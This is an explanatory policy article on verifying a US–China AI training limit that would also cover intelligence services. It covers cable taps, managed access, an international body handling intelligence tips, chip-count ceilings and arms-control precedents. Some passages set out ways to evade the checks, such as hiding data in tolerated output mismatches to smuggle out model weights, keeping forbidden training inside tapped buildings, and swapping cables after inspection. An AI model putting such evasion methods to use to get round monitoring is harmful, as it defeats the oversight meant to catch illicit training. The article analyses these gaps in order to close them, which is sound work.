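By the researchers' arithmetic, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who had misreported one record in a thousand.

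Nobody has built the device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. Its biggest leak is through the AI model's answers. The same model can give slightly different answers to the same question, so inspectors must tolerate small mismatches, which an operator could use to hide about a tenth of a bit in each token. At full output, a data centre with 200,000 chips could secretly send out a one-terabyte model in under three days, and a classified cluster of 8,000 chips could do so in about two months. Developers can reduce the leak by making models' answers exactly reproducible, which some can already do.

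The tap has another weakness when the operator is an intelligence service. It is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the building, but a service could train a forbidden model and use it to sort intercepts in the same building, so the weights would never cross the tapped cables. Taps between the chips might catch the training run, but the best versions need redesigned hardware.

The service would also have to keep the intercepts and analysts' questions it had sent to the chips, in case inspectors picked them for checking. If they did, the service would have to rerun that work on computers supplied by a rival. Few services would agree to this for live operations, even if the computers were in a room they guarded themselves.

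Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. This makes it easier to inspect companies. But intelligence services want above all to keep foreigners out of their buildings, so they need the missing technology more than anyone else does.

### An international body that checks national tips

National services could also pass tips to an international body, which would investigate before accusing anyone. The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is the most detailed plan of this kind. A Coalition Technical Body would run inspections under a council led by the United States and China. One of its divisions would gather declarations, inspection results and intelligence from member states. The body would have no spies of its own. The United States and China would also use their existing intelligence services to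 verify compliance themselves.

The draft does not exempt intelligence services from the training limit. It would let sensitive data centres have more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues admit that other countries might find this unfair. Other clauses would make the concession hard to use:

- If the technical body could not be sure what some chips were doing, their owner would have to switch them off. The draft's commentary estimates that secure monitoring built into chips is two to five years away. A service that refused inspectors might have to shut down its cluster until then.
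- Any training run above 10²² operations, about a week's work for 16 H100s, would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The technical body's staff could examine the training data under supervision. If the NSA wanted to train a model of that size on intercepts, it would need a Chinese signature.

The United States and China could each shield their intelligence services, because each could veto the technical body's decisions. A challenge inspection would also need the consent of both, so either could block an inspection of its own service. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention no state can block one alone. Using the veto would look suspicious, which might discourage it.

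The draft's rules on sharing intelligence also conflict. The commentary suggests borrowing the "third-party rule", under which a service cannot pass on a secret without permission from the service that supplied it. But the agreement requires the technical body to give everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. If Britain reported a hidden Chinese data centre, China would see the report and could start looking for the source.

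After the UNSCOM scandal, a UN panel advised that intelligence should flow only to the inspectors. The draft would send it back to two intelligence services because, as Scher and colleagues reason, neither government would trust information that someone else had filtered. A better compromise would share all inspection results with both powers but let each service decide who saw its tips. The technical body would then need its own evidence, such as commercial satellite pictures or a visit, before it accused anyone.

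The draft also borrows from the 1972 treaty on anti-missile defences by banning interference with national technical means and concealment meant to defeat them. The 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons went further and made both sides share nearly all the data their missiles transmitted during tests.

These clauses mostly protected satellites and other ways of watching from a distance. Scher and colleagues include "cyber" tools in their definition. Under a literal reading, a government might break its promise by fixing a software flaw that a rival's hackers were using to monitor it. The clause covers only methods that comply with international law, but governments disagree about whether hacking does. A safer version would ban measures whose only purpose is to hide chips, such as disguising cooling towers, and allow ordinary computer security.

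### Separating testers from hackers

The NSA has a conflict of interest if it both tests AI models and breaks into foreign computers. The conflict would be smaller if a civilian body did the testing, as in Britain, and the NSA only supplied secret test questions and advice.

A firmer separation would need rules for how testers handle the software flaws that models find. Testers could report each flaw directly to the software's maker by a fixed deadline and keep a record of everyone who saw it. Staff on loan from a hacking unit could wait a year before returning to that unit.

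Foreign governments would have more reason to believe a civilian body's results, especially if testers from both countries examined the same model in a trusted cluster. A hash of the weights could later show whether the company had released the version they tested. But Scher and Thiergart warn that the tests may be unable to establish many important properties of a model. Separation also does not address secret training runs, and an agency that lost early access to companies' models might have more reason to train its own.

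| Design | Covers secret compute? | Protects secrets? | Convinces a rival? | Resists abuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | No | Fully | No | No, the fleet can grow |
| Chip count with a ceiling | Quantity only | Well | Partly | Fairly well |
| Managed access | Chips on site, not past work | Fairly well | Partly | Inspectors might spy |
| Taps and trusted clusters | Potentially | Unproven | Potentially | Unproven |
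| International body using national tips | If the tips are good | If services control their tips | More than one state's word would | Services can choose what to report |
| Separate tester | No | Well | On test results | Better than a single agency |

The most practical starting point is a chip count with a ceiling, backed by managed access. Neither needs much new technology, and on-site inspectors could check the count. Governments could add taps after engineers had built them and tested them by attacking them.

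### How much compute could be exempt?

Suppose the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Each has one classified cluster, and inspectors may count its chips but not see what they run. The American cluster has 160,000 H100-equivalents, about what the requested $9 billion would buy. The Chinese cluster has 80,000, the higher of the two earlier guesses. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the American cluster could finish a forbidden run in nine days and the Chinese one in 18.

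Both governments want at least six months' warning. Rearranging the formula for breakout time gives the largest fleet that each could exempt:

Ceiling = training limit ÷ (warning period × 8 × 10¹⁴ per second)

Six months is about 1.56 × 10⁷ seconds, so the ceiling is about 8,000 H100-equivalents. The United States would have to put 152,000 of its classified chips under closer monitoring, and China 72,000. Other limits and warning periods give these ceilings:

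| Training limit | 3 months' warning | 6 months' warning | 2 years' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 160 | 80 | 20 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 1,600 | 800 | 200 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 16,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| A run the size of Grok 3's | 64,000 | 32,000 | 8,000 |

The training limit would have to be about 2 × 10²⁷ operations, five times Grok 3's training run, for the whole American cluster to stay exempt with six months' warning.

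The ceiling gives a rival time, but the rival would still need spies, power readings or a challenge inspection to learn within the six months that a run has begun. A ceiling based on a two-year run is safer because, by Parshall's formula, that is about the longest run worth starting even under a strict treaty. At a limit of 10²⁶ operations, it would leave each side 2,000 exempt chips. Reading a whole country's messages takes only 1,700, so the ceiling would do little to restrain mass surveillance.

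Hidden chips make an exemption much riskier, because a cheating state could add them to its exempt ones. Satellites may miss a cluster of up to 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than the six-month ceiling of 8,000. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 1.1 million AI chips belong to owners in China that nobody has identified by name, and the ceiling is less than 1% of that. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and six months' warning, there may be no safe exemption until inspectors get better at finding hidden chips. With a limit the size of Grok 3's run, each side could subtract 10,000 for hidden chips and still exempt 22,000.

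The ceiling would also have to fall as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds in a year, a ceiling of 8,000 chips would have to be lowered to about 2,700.

Limits on the connections between chips could let the services keep far more chips. During a large training run, chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data, but a model answering questions mostly sends and receives text. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. One group would take 31 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A service could therefore divide its 160,000 chips into 1,250 groups and use all of them to sort intercepts. Inspectors would check the cables without seeing the data.

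Limiting the services to slow network links looks like the most promising way to include them, but it is not secure yet. Developers are getting better at training AI models over slow links. Technicians could also swap in faster cables after an inspection, so inspectors would need seals and cameras to verify that the cables hadn't been changed.

No ceiling protects against a state that breaks the agreement openly. A government with a million monitored chips could expel the inspectors and finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 35 hours. Scher and colleagues want states to gather their chips at a limited number of sites, partly so that other countries could disable the chips more easily.

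### Would any state accept such terms?

Sceptics think that no great power would put its intelligence services under international AI oversight. In 2025, when an interviewer asked the American vice president, JD Vance, about a pause in AI development, he said he did not know and asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" (quoted by Cankaya and colleagues). Intelligence services have a further reason to refuse, because an inspection that went wrong could expose their sources.

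Even people who favour verification see little demand for it. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) says that states are probably less willing to accept costly checks on AI than on nuclear weapons, because they give AI security a lower priority. It adds that this may change as the risks become more pressing.

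Nuclear arms control is in poor condition. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* describes a sharp decline in cooperation between the United States and Russia and in Russia's compliance with its commitments. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

Supporters of arms control reply that governments once said much the same about missiles. For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory as a cover for spying. But the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American inspectors monitor the gates of a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray large vehicles leaving the factory, but could not enter it. Under START, the two sides confidentially shared the locations and site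 diagrams of their strategic weapons and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years.

The United States had long demanded inspections almost anywhere at short notice. When the Soviet Union began to agree in 1987, American officials realised what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States, and they narrowed the proposal.

These treaties succeeded partly because they kept inspectors away from the greatest secrets. They limited missiles and bombers, which are big enough to count from outside, and did not require anyone to open a warhead. No arms control treaty has ever given a rival access to an intelligence agency's computers, so this precedent supports counting chips or checking cables much better than it supports showing Chinese inspectors the NSA's training data.

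Governments' willingness can also change quickly. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as evidence that a severe scare can push even rivals to cooperate. The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed within a year. An AI disaster might have the same effect, but negotiators in a hurry can only use equipment that already works. Inspectors of a classified data centre would need taps and trusted clusters that engineers have yet to build, whereas the missile inspectors in 1987 needed little more than scales and X-ray machines.
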